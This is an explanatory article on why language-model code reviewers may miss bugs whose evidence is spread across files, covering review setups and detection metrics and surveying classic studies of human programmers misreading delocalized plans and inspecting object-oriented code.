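# Where language models miss bugs when reviewing code whose logic is scattered

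## Code review, scattered logic and what counts as a blind spot

In code review, someone other than the author reads a change to a program, usually before the change is added. Reviewers look for bugs and for code that colleagues will struggle to understand later. According to Google's book on software engineering, the company's engineers review essentially every change, and at least one colleague must mark it "looks good to me" before the author may add it. Language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now do a good part of this reading. On GitHub, a large website where developers store and discuss code, GitHub's Copilot reviewer accounts for more than one in five code reviews, according to *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting*, and more than 12,000 organisations run it automatically on every proposed change. Models also write much of the code under review,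 so a bug that a model reviewer misses may reach users before any person has read the code.

Some bugs are hard to see because each piece of code looks sensible on its own and the error lies in how the pieces work together. Researchers can test whether language models miss these bugs more often than other bugs, but the result depends a good deal on what the model was shown and how the researchers count a miss.

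### From codebase to decision

A codebase is the full set of files that make up a program, including its tests and settings. Developers keep it in a repository, which also records past versions. To change the program, a developer edits a copy and proposes the edits to the others, usually through a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. The pull request includes a description, the results of automated tests and a diff, which lists the lines the change adds and removes, generally with a few unchanged lines around each edit to show where it belongs. A ten-line edit to a million-line program produces a diff that fits on one screen, and reviewers see the rest of the program only if they look for it.

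GitHub's *Pull request reviews* lists three ways a human reviewer can finish: leave a comment, approve the change, or request changes before it can go in. Model reviewers often have less formal power. The tool documented in Anthropic's *Code Review* posts comments ranked by severity but neither approves nor blocks anything. A review with no comments can still work as approval. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, which describes the reviewer that OpenAI built for its coding system Codex, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) warn that teams could start treating a clean review as a guarantee of safety.

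### An invented example: the timeout

Suppose a program runs jobs for its users and stops any job that takes too long. (The example is an illustration, not a real case.) A pull request changes one line in the settings file:

```diff
  # settings.py
  def job_timeout():
-     return config["timeout"]           # seconds
+     return config["timeout"] * 1000    # milliseconds
```

The description explains that a new network library expects milliseconds. The arithmetic is right and the comment matches the code. But another file, which the author did not touch, contains this line:

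```python
# scheduler.py
deadline = time.time() + job_timeout()
```

The clock in that line counts seconds. With a timeout of 30, the scheduler used to stop a stuck job after 30 seconds. After the change, it waits 30,000 seconds, or eight hours and twenty minutes.

The two lines are part of one plan, to set a time limit and enforce it. Researchers who study how programmers understand code use "plan" to mean a familiar technique for achieving a goal. They call logic scattered, or "delocalized", when the lines that carry out a plan are far apart, in different functions or files. The term "delocalized" dates to work at Yale in the 1980s.

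A model that receives only the diff cannot establish that this bug exists. It can reasonably ask whether every caller of the function expects milliseconds, but the question would be just as reasonable if the author had already updated every caller, so asking it doesn't show that the model has detected the bug. Trębacz and colleagues note that most earlier attempts at automated review used the diff with at most a little surrounding code, because that gives the fastest review.

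In other systems, a person or, more often, a program selects code in advance to add to the diff, and the model has to work with that selection. *AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tried search methods that supply three snippets resembling the change. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) used three fixed packages of roughly 2,000 to 2,500 tokens (fragments of words). The first contained the diff and a short summary, the second added surrounding code, and the third also added outlines of the tests. Whether a model in such a system can find the timeout bug depends on whether the package includes the scheduler's line. A rule that follows imports, the statements by which one file declares that it uses another, would probably include it. A search that returns three snippets might return three other callers, all of which work correctly with milliseconds.

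A review agent is a language model that can open files, search and run commands while it reviews. In GitHub's *Better tools made Copilot code review worse*, the engineer Napalys Klicius describes the routine the company wanted from its agent. The agent should start from the diff and form a narrow question, such as where else the program calls this function or uses this setting. It should then search for those places, read only the relevant lines and decide. For the timeout change, a search for `job_timeout` finds the scheduler, and the agent then needs to read only one more line. It could also start a job that never ends and time how long the program takes to stop it. But the agent may never run the search, or it may read the scheduler's line without noticing that the clock counts seconds.

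Deployed products have moved toward agents. GitHub announced its own change in *Copilot code review now runs on an agentic architecture* (March 2026). Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5 caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when it could access the repository and run code. Older results from diff-only experiments are therefore a poor guide to current tools. Those experiments also test something different, because a diff-only model misses the scheduler for lack of evidence that an agent could have retrieved.

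### Where the evidence for a defect can lie

Small alterations to the example move the decisive evidence from place to place.

| Where the evidence lies | Variant of the timeout bug | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| The changed lines | The new line multiplies by 100 instead of 1,000 | The diff |
| The same file | An unchanged function lower in `settings.py` adds 5 to the result, meaning five seconds of grace | The rest of the file |
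| Other files | The scheduler adds the result to a clock that counts seconds | `scheduler.py` |
| Project knowledge | Customers' own scripts call the function, and the team has promised them stable units | The promise, which may exist only in colleagues' memories |
| A run of the program | The network library silently ignores any limit above 10,000 | A test against a slow connection |

A defect is diff-visible if a reviewer can recognise it from the changed lines alone, and non-local otherwise. A non-local defect with evidence in more than one file is a cross-file defect. In one of Kumar's real examples, a change handles `info > 0` but omits the case `info < 0`, which is a diff-visible defect. In another, a change to one module exposed a problem in how another file's tests clean up after themselves, which is a cross-file defect.

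How common each kind is depends partly on who sorts them. Zhang and colleagues had at least two experienced engineers judge each of 1,505 review comments. A reviewer could have written 754 of the comments from the diff alone, while 518 required the whole file and 233 required material from the wider repository. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, used a language model to label bugs from public projects and classed 46.1 percent as diff-visible. They checked 40 of the labels by hand and found a kappa of 0.68, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

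Kumar's dataset looks much more local, with 232 of 350 pull requests in the directly visible class, but that figure is probably too high. Kumar sorted the pull requests by whether the human reviewer's comment pointed at lines inside the diff. Someone who had spotted the scheduler problem might well attach the comment to the changed line in `settings.py`, since that is where the author has to act, and the bug would then count as visible. (The same paper elsewhere gives the share of this class as 34 percent, which its own counts contradict.)

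### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a reviewer checks 20 pull requests. Ten contain one known defect each, and ten are acceptable. The reviewer posts 12 comments, six of which each identify a different known defect. Its recall, the share of known defects it reports, is 6 out of 10, or 60 percent. If the other six comments are all mistaken, its precision, the share of its comments that are correct, is 6 out of 12, or 50 percent. If it rejects three of the ten acceptable changes, its over-rejection rate is 30 percent.

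Precision is the least reliable of these numbers in practice, because a comment that matches no known defect may still be right. Zhang and colleagues started from 391 issues that the original human reviewers had raised, and their engineers confirmed another 1,114 that models had proposed. A reviewer can raise its recall by posting more comments, so Yang and colleagues report recall@5, which counts only the five findings the reviewer ranks highest. The best agent they tested caught 71.9 percent of known bugs in public projects by that measure.

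Where the reviewer has to give a verdict, a high detection rate alone proves little, because a reviewer can catch every defective change by rejecting everything. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures over-rejection as well. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes this tendency as systematic "overcorrection" in models that judge, without running tests, whether code meets its requirements. A verdict is also less specific than a comment, so a reviewer that rejects the timeout change because of the function's name is credited with catching a defect it didn't find.

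Two people can describe the scheduler bug in different words, so many benchmarks use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a review comment describes the known defect. Researchers check a sample of its decisions by hand. Yang and colleagues also take the majority vote of three judges from different companies, because a judge may favour the output of its own model family.

Reviewers also differ in how sure they must be before they comment. Trębacz and colleagues define the value of a comment as the chance that it is correct times the cost it saves, minus the cost of checking it, minus the chance that it is wrong times the cost of a false alarm. In a made-up example, a correct comment saves 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment with a 50 percent chance of being correct is then worth 30 − 10 − 5 = 15 minutes. At a 20 percent chance,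 it is worth 12 − 10 − 8 = −6 minutes, so the reviewer should leave it out. OpenAI accepted somewhat lower recall based on this reasoning.

This could matter especially for scattered logic. A model will often be less certain of a bug that depends on two distant files than of a wrong number on a changed line, so a model tuned for precision may drop the cross-file bug from its review first. The defect then counts as a miss even though the model noticed it.

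### What would show a blind spot

"Blind spot" has a fairly exact meaning in research on image recognition. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) looks for sets of images that share a concept people can understand and on which a classifier does significantly worse. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) gives the example of a model that is less accurate on images of tennis rackets without people than on other images. A group defined only as "pictures the model got wrong" would not qualify, because nobody could tell in advance which pictures belong to it.

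In code review, a blind spot is a recognizable class of defects that a reviewer misses more often than comparable defects outside the class. The main difficulty is deciding which defects are comparable. Suppose a reviewer finds 80 percent of defects in small changes and 40 percent in large ones, wherever the evidence lies. Of 100 diff-visible defects, 80 of them in small changes, it finds 64 + 8 = 72. Of 100 cross-file defects, only 20 of them in small changes, it finds 16 + 32 = 48. The 24-point gap comes entirely from the size of the changes. Differences in severity can mislead in the same way. *From Static to Dynamic* (2026), which tests models on multi-round reviews, found that hit rates vary with severity and that milder defects are often subtler and easier to overlook.

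The cleanest remedy is an experiment with two copies of the program, moving the scheduler's line into `settings.py` in one and leaving it in `scheduler.py` in the other. The diff, the mistake and the damage stay the same, and only the distance changes. With bugs from real projects, researchers have to adjust statistically instead. Yang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of detection change with one factor while the others stay fixed. They included the size of the change, the severity of the bug and its visibility in the diff in the same model. They caution that the results are associations, which unmeasured factors could still distort.

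To count as a blind spot, a gap that persists under controlled conditions should also appear in more than one model. If only one model misses cross-file defects, the cause may be a quirk of its training or instructions, and a second model could catch the defects it misses. The same gap across models from several developers would suggest a more general cause. Each model needs access to the evidence required to find the defect, or the experiment measures only the effect of what the researchers left out.

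The class of bugs has to be narrow enough to isolate scattered logic. Yang and colleagues' regression compares bugs visible in the diff with all others, so it pools cross-file bugs with bugs that require project knowledge or running the program. A reviewer could do badly on that pool because it had no information about what a team had promised its customers, even if it could easily follow a value from one file to the next.

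## The Yale study of 1986: expert programmers misread a small database program

The idea that code is harder to understand when related parts are far apart comes from research on people. For *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension* (1986), Stanley Letovsky and Elliot Soloway filmed professional programmers adding a feature to a database program of about 300 lines. The programmers had good documentation and most had years of experience, but some still misread lines whose purpose depended on code elsewhere in the program. Letovsky was then a doctoral student in artificial intelligence at Yale, where Soloway led a group that studied programming as a form of human thinking.

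### Goals, plans and distance

In Letovsky and Soloway's model, a programmer breaks each goal into smaller goals until only lines of code remain, and a reader has to work backwards from the lines to the intentions. Experienced programmers know many plans by heart, as chess experts know recurring patterns of pieces, so they can often recognize the intention from one telling line. A reader who sees `Total = Total + New` inside a loop that reads numbers knows at once that the program is adding them up.

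Plans don't correspond neatly to procedures, the named blocks into which programmers divide their code. Letovsky and Soloway describe mergesort, a standard way of sorting a list, as a mixture of four plans: one for working through a branching structure, one for splitting a sequence in two, one for sorting pairs and one for merging sorted lists. Most programming languages offer no way to write the four separately and then combine them. The lines of different plans therefore end up mixed together, and the lines of a single plan can end up far apart, like these two:

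```fortran
IREC = 0
C     ... many lines later ...
IF (IREC .EQ. 0) WRITE(6, *) "Record not found."
```

When the lines are side by side, it is easy to see that zero means the program has not found the record. According to Letovsky and Soloway, programmers who see only the first line guess its purpose from the surrounding code, the documentation and the variable names, rather than suspending judgment or jumping ahead to see what happens to `IREC`. The guess is often right, but Letovsky and Soloway's central claim is that readers are less likely to recognize a plan correctly when its lines are spread out.

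Code is sometimes scattered for good reason. In *Understanding Interleaved Code*, Rugaber, Stirewalt and Wills analyzed a Fortran routine from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory that finds the point on an ellipsoid nearest to a given line. To keep the arithmetic accurate for very large and very small inputs, the routine divides the measurements by a common factor near the start and multiplies the answer by the same factor before returning it. The two parts of this plan have to be separate because the calculation goes between them. Anyone who adds another exit to the routine must remember to multiply there too. Rugaber and colleagues found that programmers also mix plans to save computation, and sometimes do so by accident when they patch code hastily.

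### Six programmers and a missing command

The Yale program, PDB, stored names, addresses and phone numbers and had 15 routines written in Fortran 77. Letovsky and Soloway recruited four expert maintainers, with three to 20 years of professional experience, and two juniors with less than three. They asked each of the six to add a way for users to restore a record deleted earlier in the same session. Three finished within the 90 minutes allowed.

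The documentation included an overview, descriptions of the database file and of each routine and its variables, a chart of which routines called which, and a sample session. Some of the programmers said the documentation was better than average.

The programmers talked freely as they worked, explaining what they were looking at and why, and an interviewer prodded them when they went quiet. Psychologists call this a think-aloud protocol. It suits the question well because the tape can show which lines a programmer had read when a mistaken belief formed, while a test of the finished code would show only that something had gone wrong. The researchers acknowledge that the tapes take so long to analyse that studies of this kind nearly always have few subjects, who may be unusual, and that spoken remarks are hard to quantify.

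### The change counter

One programmer wrote the new RESTORE routine by copying the existing DELETE routine and adapting it, a common tactic among the six. He didn't understand a line in DELETE that added one to a variable called `NCHNGE`. He looked up the variable in the documentation, which described it as the number of changes made to the database during the current session. "Is restoring a record a change? I guess so," he said, and kept the line.

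The line that would have corrected him was in the main routine, which he was not looking at:

```fortran
C     In DELETE, and now also in RESTORE
NCHNGE = NCHNGE + 1

C     In the main routine
IF (NCHNGE .NE. 0) CALL PUTDB( ...)
```

`PUTDB` writes the database back to its file. The program counts changes only so that it can decide, at the end of a session, whether it has anything to save. Programmers call this a dirty-bit plan. Restoring a record undoes a deletion that the program has already counted, so RESTORE should subtract one. Suppose a user opens the program, deletes a record, thinks better of it, restores the record and quits:

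| Step | Counter with the copied line | Counter with the correct line |
|---|---|---|
| Start of session | 0 | 0 |
| Delete the record | 1 | 1 |
| Restore the record | 2 | 0 |
| Quit | Program rewrites the file | Program skips the write |

The copied line causes one unnecessary write, and the user loses no data. A similar misunderstanding could do more damage in another routine. If a programmer thought `NCHNGE` was only a statistic and left it out of a new command for correcting phone numbers, a user who made one correction and quit would lose the correction.

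The programmer checked the documentation, and the description he found was accurate. Letovsky and Soloway explain the failure by distinguishing a variable's role (what it holds) from its goal (why the program keeps it). The documentation gave only the role. A reviewer who compared the new routine with DELETE and the documentation would have found that all three agreed. The defect is non-local because only the line in the main routine exposes it.

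### A zero with an unexpected purpose

DELETE contained a second puzzling line. The routine doesn't erase a record. It marks the record as deleted, and then sets `IREC` to zero:

```fortran
STATUS(IREC) = "deleted"
IREC = 0
```

According to the documentation, `IREC` held the position of the current record, or zero if there was none. Users often perform two operations on the same person's record, so the search routine first checked whether the new command concerned the same name as the last one. If it did, the routine skipped the search and reused the old position. After a deletion, this shortcut would have led the program back to a record it was supposed to ignore, so the program set `IREC` to zero to prevent that. Neither the documentation nor the code around that assignment mentioned this purpose.

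Four of the six programmers reacted visibly to this line, and the other two read past it without comment. One of the four was very confused and followed the variable forward through the program until he found out what the zero did. Another, who had more experience, immediately explained that the record was being deleted, so the pointer should indicate that no record existed. His explanation fitted the documentation but was wrong, and his version of the program searched the whole database unnecessarily whenever a user restored a record right after deleting it. The first programmer's response shows that confusion can be useful, because it led him to look at the distant code, but two people are too few to show that experience makes readers overconfident.

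### Checks that nobody needed

In the counter and pointer examples, a programmer misunderstood one line because the rest of its plan was elsewhere. Letovsky and Soloway also found code that every reader understood line by line without noticing that the program didn't need it.

PDB held its records in an array that could hold at most `MAXREC` of them. The routine that created records refused to add one when the array was full, so the database file could never contain more than `MAXREC` records. The routine that loaded the file still checked, as it read, that the records would fit. Neither the program's original author nor any of the readers noticed that this second check was redundant. This is the weakest of the examples, because many engineers would keep the check on purpose. It would matter if someone edited the file with another program or lowered `MAXREC` later.

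The shortcut in the search routine is a better example. At the end of each command, the program copied `IREC` into a variable called `OLDREC`, and when the next command concerned the same name, it copied the value back. Nothing changed `IREC` in between, so the second copy had no effect. None of the programmers who studied the program in detail noticed this, although the similar redundancies they did notice often upset them.

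Letovsky and Soloway print a simplified version with three fewer lines and two fewer variables. It compares the name stored at position `IREC` with the new one. But DELETE sets `IREC` to zero, and Fortran arrays normally begin at position one, so after a deletion the simplified code would read outside the array. Unless lines omitted from the printed excerpt prevent this, the simplified version fails to account for the same zero, set in a distant part of the program, that had puzzled the programmers.

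The researchers concede that the redundant code caused no overt errors, but they worry about what happens to it over time. Maintainers tend to assume that every piece of code does something essential, and those who only partly understand the program are unlikely to discover otherwise. They add code and seldom remove any, so each change leaves the program larger and harder for the next person to understand.

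### When readers trust a guess

Letovsky and Soloway propose that programmers are most likely to accept an unverified assumption when checking it looks laborious, the assumption looks plausible and the matter looks unimportant. The programmer's guess about the change counter fits all three conditions. Checking it would have meant looking through other routines for uses of `NCHNGE`, the documentation made it plausible, and an inaccurate count of changes hardly sounds serious. Only someone who had seen the line in the main routine could know that the counter decided whether the program saved its data, so judging the matter's importance also required the missing information.

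This account is a hypothesis drawn from the tapes. The researchers did not make checking easier for some programmers than for others, or raise the stakes for half of them, to see whether behaviour changed. It does give a reason to expect both improvement and continued trouble from review agents. Searching for `NCHNGE` costs an agent very little, but the documentation is as plausible to an agent as to a person and may make the search look unnecessary. (Models that trust a misleading comment turn up again in tests of review agents on real bugs.)

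### Making the purpose easier to find

Letovsky and Soloway recommend one more line of documentation for the change counter, stating that the program uses the variable to decide whether to update the file at the end of the session. They believe this would have prevented the mistake. The same remedy would not work for `IREC`, because readers can already tell that the program uses this variable, the position of the current record, to reach that record. The puzzling line changes `IREC` for an unrelated reason. They call such a line a "non-normal update" and want a comment beside each one. In DELETE, the comment would explain that the zero stops the search routine from reusing the record.

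Redundant code needs a different kind of documentation, organized by plan. An entry for preventing overflow, for example, would state the goal and list every place where the number of records might increase. Seeing the loading and creating routines listed together, a maintainer would be more likely to notice that one of the checks is unnecessary. But somebody has to keep the list up to date. If a programmer later adds a command that imports records and forgets to update the entry, the next reader may not know that the list is incomplete.

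Some advocates of structured programming favoured a stricter solution, in which programmers wrote a proof of correctness alongside the code and maintainers made no assumptions. Letovsky and Soloway doubted that this would help. A proof would show that `IREC` equals zero after the line `IREC = 0`, which any reader can already see, but it would not explain why the line is there. They also thought that people could not stop making plausible assumptions, because they rely on them to understand ordinary language and stories.

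They had more hope for tools that trace data flow, the path a value takes from the line that sets it to the lines that use it. They suggested defining delocalized plans as plans whose data-flow links span widely separated parts of the code. The timeout bug fits this definition, because a value set in `settings.py` travels to `scheduler.py`. A data-flow tool would have led programmers from the counter in DELETE to the decision about saving. It also had to take little effort to use, and they distinguished the effort of starting the tool from the effort of getting a particular answer out of it. They expected programmers to prefer an occasional wrong guess to reading reams of printout.

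Letovsky and Soloway planned to test their documentation advice but had not done so when they published it. Soloway, Pinto and colleagues pursued the subject in *Designing Documentation to Compensate for Delocalized Plans* (1988). The 1986 experiment did not compare different versions of the documentation, so it can't show how many errors the extra lines would prevent.

### Reading everything or reading what seems relevant

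If local reading causes the errors, programmers who read more widely should make fewer. *Mental models and software maintenance* (Letovsky, Pinto and colleagues, 1987) examined this using videotapes of experienced programmers enhancing a personnel database. (Later papers usually credit the work to Littman and colleagues, and some date it to 1986.) Some programmers read systematically, tracing the flow of data through the program to learn how its parts affected one another. Others read as needed, concentrating on the part they expected to change. The systematic readers modified the program successfully, and the as-needed readers did not. The paper attributes the failures to interactions within the program that the as-needed readers never discovered.

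The split is strikingly clean, but the programmers chose their own way of reading. The more capable ones may have preferred to read systematically and might have succeeded without doing so. The study also shares researchers, method and type of program with the RESTORE study, so it is not independent confirmation.

Reading everything also becomes impractical as programs grow. Koenemann and Robertson (1991), in *Expert Problem Solving Strategies for Program Comprehension*, gave 12 experienced programmers a 636-line text formatter and assigned each one of four changes. None of them read the program systematically. On average they looked at about a fifth of the procedures and functions, and never saw even the names of about a quarter. They generally did well but missed some delocalized interactions. Koenemann and Robertson write that most of these would have been immediately obvious if the programmers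 had been allowed to test their changes, which they were not. For some scattered bugs, running the program may therefore help as much as reading more of it.

Karahasanović, Levine and Thomas, in *Comprehension strategies and difficulties in maintaining object-oriented systems*, studied less experienced programmers working on a larger program. They asked 38 computer science students to make two changes to a 3,600-line library system written in Java. Sixteen of the 22 systematic readers (73 percent) made both changes correctly, compared with 8 of the 16 as-needed readers (50 percent). With groups this small, the difference could easily be due to chance. The two groups took about the same time overall. This study also used a looser definition of "systematic", which covered students who tried to get an overview before they started editing.

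Nobody can read all of a 65,000-line program to make one change. In *How Effective Developers Investigate Source Code*, Robillard, Coelho and Murphy watched five developers alter the automatic saving feature of a text editor that size. The researchers' own solution involved about 65 lines in six files. The successful developers learned the main structures, wrote a detailed plan and followed references from one piece of code to another. They finished in close to half the time allowed. The unsuccessful ones skimmed and guessed. A study of five people isn't conclusive, but it suggests a workable middle course, which is to follow the connections that bear on the change and leave most of the program unread.

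### From maintaining code to reviewing it

Letovsky and Soloway had no second version of PDB with the related lines placed together, so they could not measure how much the distance between them mattered. They blame the errors on local reading combined with missing documentation, and their remedy for the counter leaves the code where it is. A more informative name than `NCHNGE` might also have prevented the mistake. They describe one programmer's error with the counter but don't report how many of the others made it.

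The programmers were also new to PDB. In *Direction and Scope of Comprehension-Related Activities by Procedural and Object-Oriented Programmers*, Corritore and Wiedenbeck studied 30 professionals working on programs of about 800 lines in two sessions, seven to ten days apart. These programmers developed a broad view of the program over time, so a maintainer who has worked on the same code for years may already know what the counter is for. A model that keeps no memory of earlier reviews starts each review unfamiliar with the code.

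Maintenance also differs from review. The programmer who copied DELETE was trying to get a feature working before his time ran out, and the counter was incidental to that. A reviewer is asked to find faults in a finished change, so an unexplained line might look more suspicious. But a reviewer can approve a change without ever having made the program work, and may spend far less than 90 minutes on it. We can't tell from Letovsky and Soloway's tapes which of these differences matters more. Later experiments on software inspection approached the question by giving people the reviewer's task.

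## Human inspectors and defects spread across classes and files

Today's code review developed from software inspection, a more formal process in which inspectors read code closely, often on paper, solely to find defects. Dunsmore, Roper and Wood (2000), in *Object-oriented inspection in the face of delocalisation*, gave this task to students at the University of Strathclyde in Glasgow and examined which defects they missed. Many of the hardest defects to find were like the change counter in the Yale program in that a reader needed information from several parts of the software to recognize them. *Investigating Effective Inspection of Object-Oriented Code* (Dunsmore, 2002) describes this experiment and two that followed, with the code, the defects and the detection rate for each.

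### How classes pull logic apart

The Yale programmers read Fortran, while the Strathclyde students read Java, an object-oriented language. A Java program consists of classes, each of which combines some data with the procedures, called methods, that work on it. It is good style to keep methods short, so a job that would fill one long Fortran routine may be split among a dozen methods in several classes.

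Inheritance and dynamic binding spread the logic further. Through inheritance, a class takes over code from a parent class, so the code that runs may not appear in the file the reader has open. With dynamic binding, the program chooses between versions of a method only while it is running. Suppose a library program calls `item.loanPeriod()`. If `item` can be a book, a video or a CD-ROM, and each class has its own `loanPeriod`, the reader has to check all three to know what the line can do. Dunsmore notes that well-organized procedural code has the same problem to a lesser degree.

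One of the defects in the first experiment shows how much a single line can depend on. A method called `purge` was supposed to delete video reservations whose date had passed. Its central lines, slightly shortened, were these:

```java
if (today.after((Reservation) reservations.elementAt(i)))
    reservations.removeElementAt(i);
```

The first line should compare today's date with the date of the reservation, but the programmer left out the call to `getDate()`, so it compares a date with a whole reservation. Java accepts this because `after` takes any object. The method returns false for anything that isn't a date, so the program never deletes an old reservation. To be sure of the mistake, a reader has to know what `elementAt` returns, what `after` accepts and what the `Reservation` class offers, none of which is in the method. Nine of the 18 students who had this defect in their code found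 it.

### The first experiment: a library system

Forty-seven third-year computer science students enrolled, and 41 took part to the end. They had spent six weeks writing their own library systems, so they knew what such a program should do. They then had up to two hours to inspect about 200 lines of new Java code, reading in whatever way they liked. The code came in two versions, each with ten defects. The course lecturer had introduced some of the defects by accident, and the researchers planted the rest.

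The students found between six and seven of the ten defects on average. At least half of them missed each of eight of the 20 defects across the two versions, and six of those eight required information from outside the 200 lines. One defect that nobody found seems to appear in both versions and so to be counted twice. The published detection rates average 51 percent for the nine defects that depended on outside information and 76 percent for the other 11.

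Three of the nine defects were exceptions. Every student found one, and 91 percent found another. Both contradicted the class diagram the students had been given and what they knew about libraries, so the code looked wrong even though the evidence within it was distant. Students could find the third, as 74 percent did, by making a sensible guess about the method.

The line between local defects and the others is also debatable. Only a third of the students in one group noticed a misplaced call to `purge`, and most of those noticed it late. They had to understand what `purge` did, and its code came further down. Dunsmore counts this as a local defect because all the relevant code was within the 200 lines. The times students wrote beside each defect suggest that most read from top to bottom and did not jump to a method when they met a call to it.

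Dunsmore also surveyed 13 software professionals, and 12 of them ticked "distributed across multiple classes" as a feature of problematic defects. The sample was small, and the volunteers chose from a list based on the experiment, but their answers make it less likely that only students have this difficulty.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of distance. The researchers did not plant the same mistake once near its evidence and once far from it, and some of the non-local defects were hard to find for other reasons. The defect nobody found involved deleting items from a list while looping over it, a mistake programmers can make without noticing even when the whole loop is in front of them.

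### Making readers write down what the code does

A stricter way of reading might help if inspectors miss distant evidence because they don't look for it. For the second experiment, the researchers devised a technique they called systematic reading. Inspectors start with the classes and methods that depend least on others. They write a short description, or abstraction, of each method, and follow any references they need to understand to write it. When a later method calls an earlier one, they can consult the description instead of rereading the code.

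Dunsmore illustrates this with a method that should report whether an email address belongs to a registered user. It sets a variable called `found` to false, goes through the users, and sets `found` to false again when it finds a match. The code looks ordinary at a glance, but an inspector who writes down that it "returns false if the address matches a user, otherwise returns false" is unlikely to miss the bug.

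Fifty-three students inspected two additions to a hotel booking system, one by reading freely and, two weeks later, the other by reading systematically. In the code for booking a gym, students found an average of 3.4 of 13 defects with free reading and 3.9 with systematic reading. In the code for booking conference rooms, the averages were 3.0 and 3.4 of 10 defects. Neither difference was statistically significant, and since everyone used the systematic technique second, practice could account for some of the improvement.

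Detection rates differed more between the two groups on individual defects. Free readers missed three defects altogether, all of them delocalized, while 12 to 32 percent of systematic readers found each one. But 75 percent of free readers found a call that passed its values in the wrong order, compared with 32 percent of systematic readers, even though the systematic readers had already inspected the method being called and had a description of it on their desks. Dunsmore suspects that the technique discouraged them from looking back because it has readers work steadily forward.

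### Checklist, systematic reading and use cases compared

The third experiment, also the subject of *The development and evaluation of three diverse techniques for object-oriented code inspection* (Dunsmore, Roper and Wood, 2003), divided 69 students into three groups of 23. Each group had 90 minutes to inspect about 200 lines from an airline booking system. The code contained 14 defects, eight of them delocalized.

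One group used a checklist of 18 questions, such as whether the code calls the correct method on the correct object. Inspectors could use the checklist to decide what to check, but they had to find any information they needed from elsewhere in the code themselves. The second group used a slightly simplified form of systematic reading and could consult ready-made descriptions of the classes that an earlier inspection would have covered.

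The third group worked from use cases, which are short accounts of something a user wants to do. They turned each one into scenarios and traced these through a sequence diagram, a chart of which object calls which. The diagram shows the connections between distant parts of the code, and the scenario gives the expected result. In the training example, a customer may cancel a booking only if the flight leaves tomorrow or later. The program relies on a method called `isEarlierThanTomorrow`, which checks only whether the flight leaves today. An inspector who tries the scenario "the flight has already departed" will see that the program treats a flight from last week as a future one, so its passenger could claim a refund.

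The percentages below for the two kinds of defect are averages of the rates that Dunsmore gives for each defect.

| Technique | Defects found, of 14 | Delocalized defects (8) | Local defects (6) | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 7.3 | 45% | 63% | 72 minutes |
| Systematic reading | 6.2 | 46% | 42% | 77 minutes |
| Use cases | 5.7 | 37% | 46% | 82 minutes |

Dunsmore concludes that the checklist worked best overall and that systematic reading was more effective for delocalized defects. The averages give little support to the second claim. Systematic readers beat the checklist group on five of the eight delocalized defects, but none of them noticed a missing method call that 26 percent of the checklist group found, and the two groups were level on average across the eight. The gap between local and delocalized defects disappeared under systematic reading because those students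 missed more of the local ones, so its disappearance doesn't reflect an improvement.

The checklist group also had an advantage, because the researchers wrote the checklist's questions from the defects in their first two experiments, and 11 of the 14 new defects were similar in style. One question was whether a method uses all its parameters. On the defect this question describes, the checklist group scored 83 percent and the other two groups scored 26 and 22 percent. The overall difference between the three techniques was significant only at the 10 percent level, and Dunsmore calculated that the groups were too small to detect a moderate effect reliably.

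Systematic reading seemed to suit weaker students. In the other two groups, students with better marks in earlier programming courses tended to find more defects, but in the systematic group the trend was slightly reversed. It is unknown whether experienced engineers would find the technique equally constraining, because all three experiments used third-year students who had never inspected code before. The complete programs were at most a few thousand lines long. In a large system, an inspector who followed every reference could end up reading many times the 200 lines they set out to read. Planted defects are also far denser than natural ones, and people read a page differently when they know it contains ten mistakes than when they expect none.

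### Professionals, real changes and working memory

Baum, Schneider and Bacchelli (2019), in *Associating Working Memory Capacity and Code Change Ordering with Code Review Performance*, came closer to modern review. Of the 50 people who completed their experiment, 46 were professionals. Each reviewed three changes to jEdit, an open-source text editor, in a web page that showed the old and new code side by side. The first change covered about 30 lines in two files. For the other two, reviewers saw 233 and 490 lines, each across seven files. The changes contained three, ten and nine defects, counting both the planted defects and those already there.

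The researchers wanted to know whether working memory, which holds information while a person is using it, limits what reviewers can find. Linking two distant pieces of code should take more of it than judging one. They defined a delocalized defect as one that a reviewer can find only by combining knowledge of several parts of the code, or can find much more easily that way. Six of the 22 defects qualified. This one, again shortened, was in the smallest change:

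```java
// VFSDirectoryEntryTableModel.java
void columnMoved(int from, int to) { ... }

// VFSDirectoryEntryTable.java
model.columnMoved(e.getToIndex(), e.getFromIndex());
```

The call passes the two positions in the wrong order. The relevant lines are in different files, but the change adds both, so the defect is scattered but still visible in the diff. Reviewers could not open the rest of the program and did not need to. In the Strathclyde library experiment, by contrast, the students had to look outside the code under inspection. Baum and colleagues mainly tested whether people can combine evidence they have already been shown.

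Forty-five of the reviewers also took a memory test, which required remembering letters while solving small sums. The researchers measured the correlation between memory scores and the number of defects found using Kendall's tau, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they agree completely. Tau was 0.24 for delocalized defects, a modest but statistically significant correlation, and −0.01 for the other defects. The results therefore supported the hypothesis that reviewers with better memory find more delocalized defects, but not the broader hypothesis that they find more defects of every kind.

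The link between memory and finding delocalized defects held, but on rather thin evidence. Three of the six delocalized defects were the same mistake, swapped values in a call. Finding these defects correlated more strongly with time spent reviewing (0.44) than with memory, and many people with high memory scores found few of them. Because researchers can't assign people a better memory, the result is a correlation that some unmeasured ability could explain.

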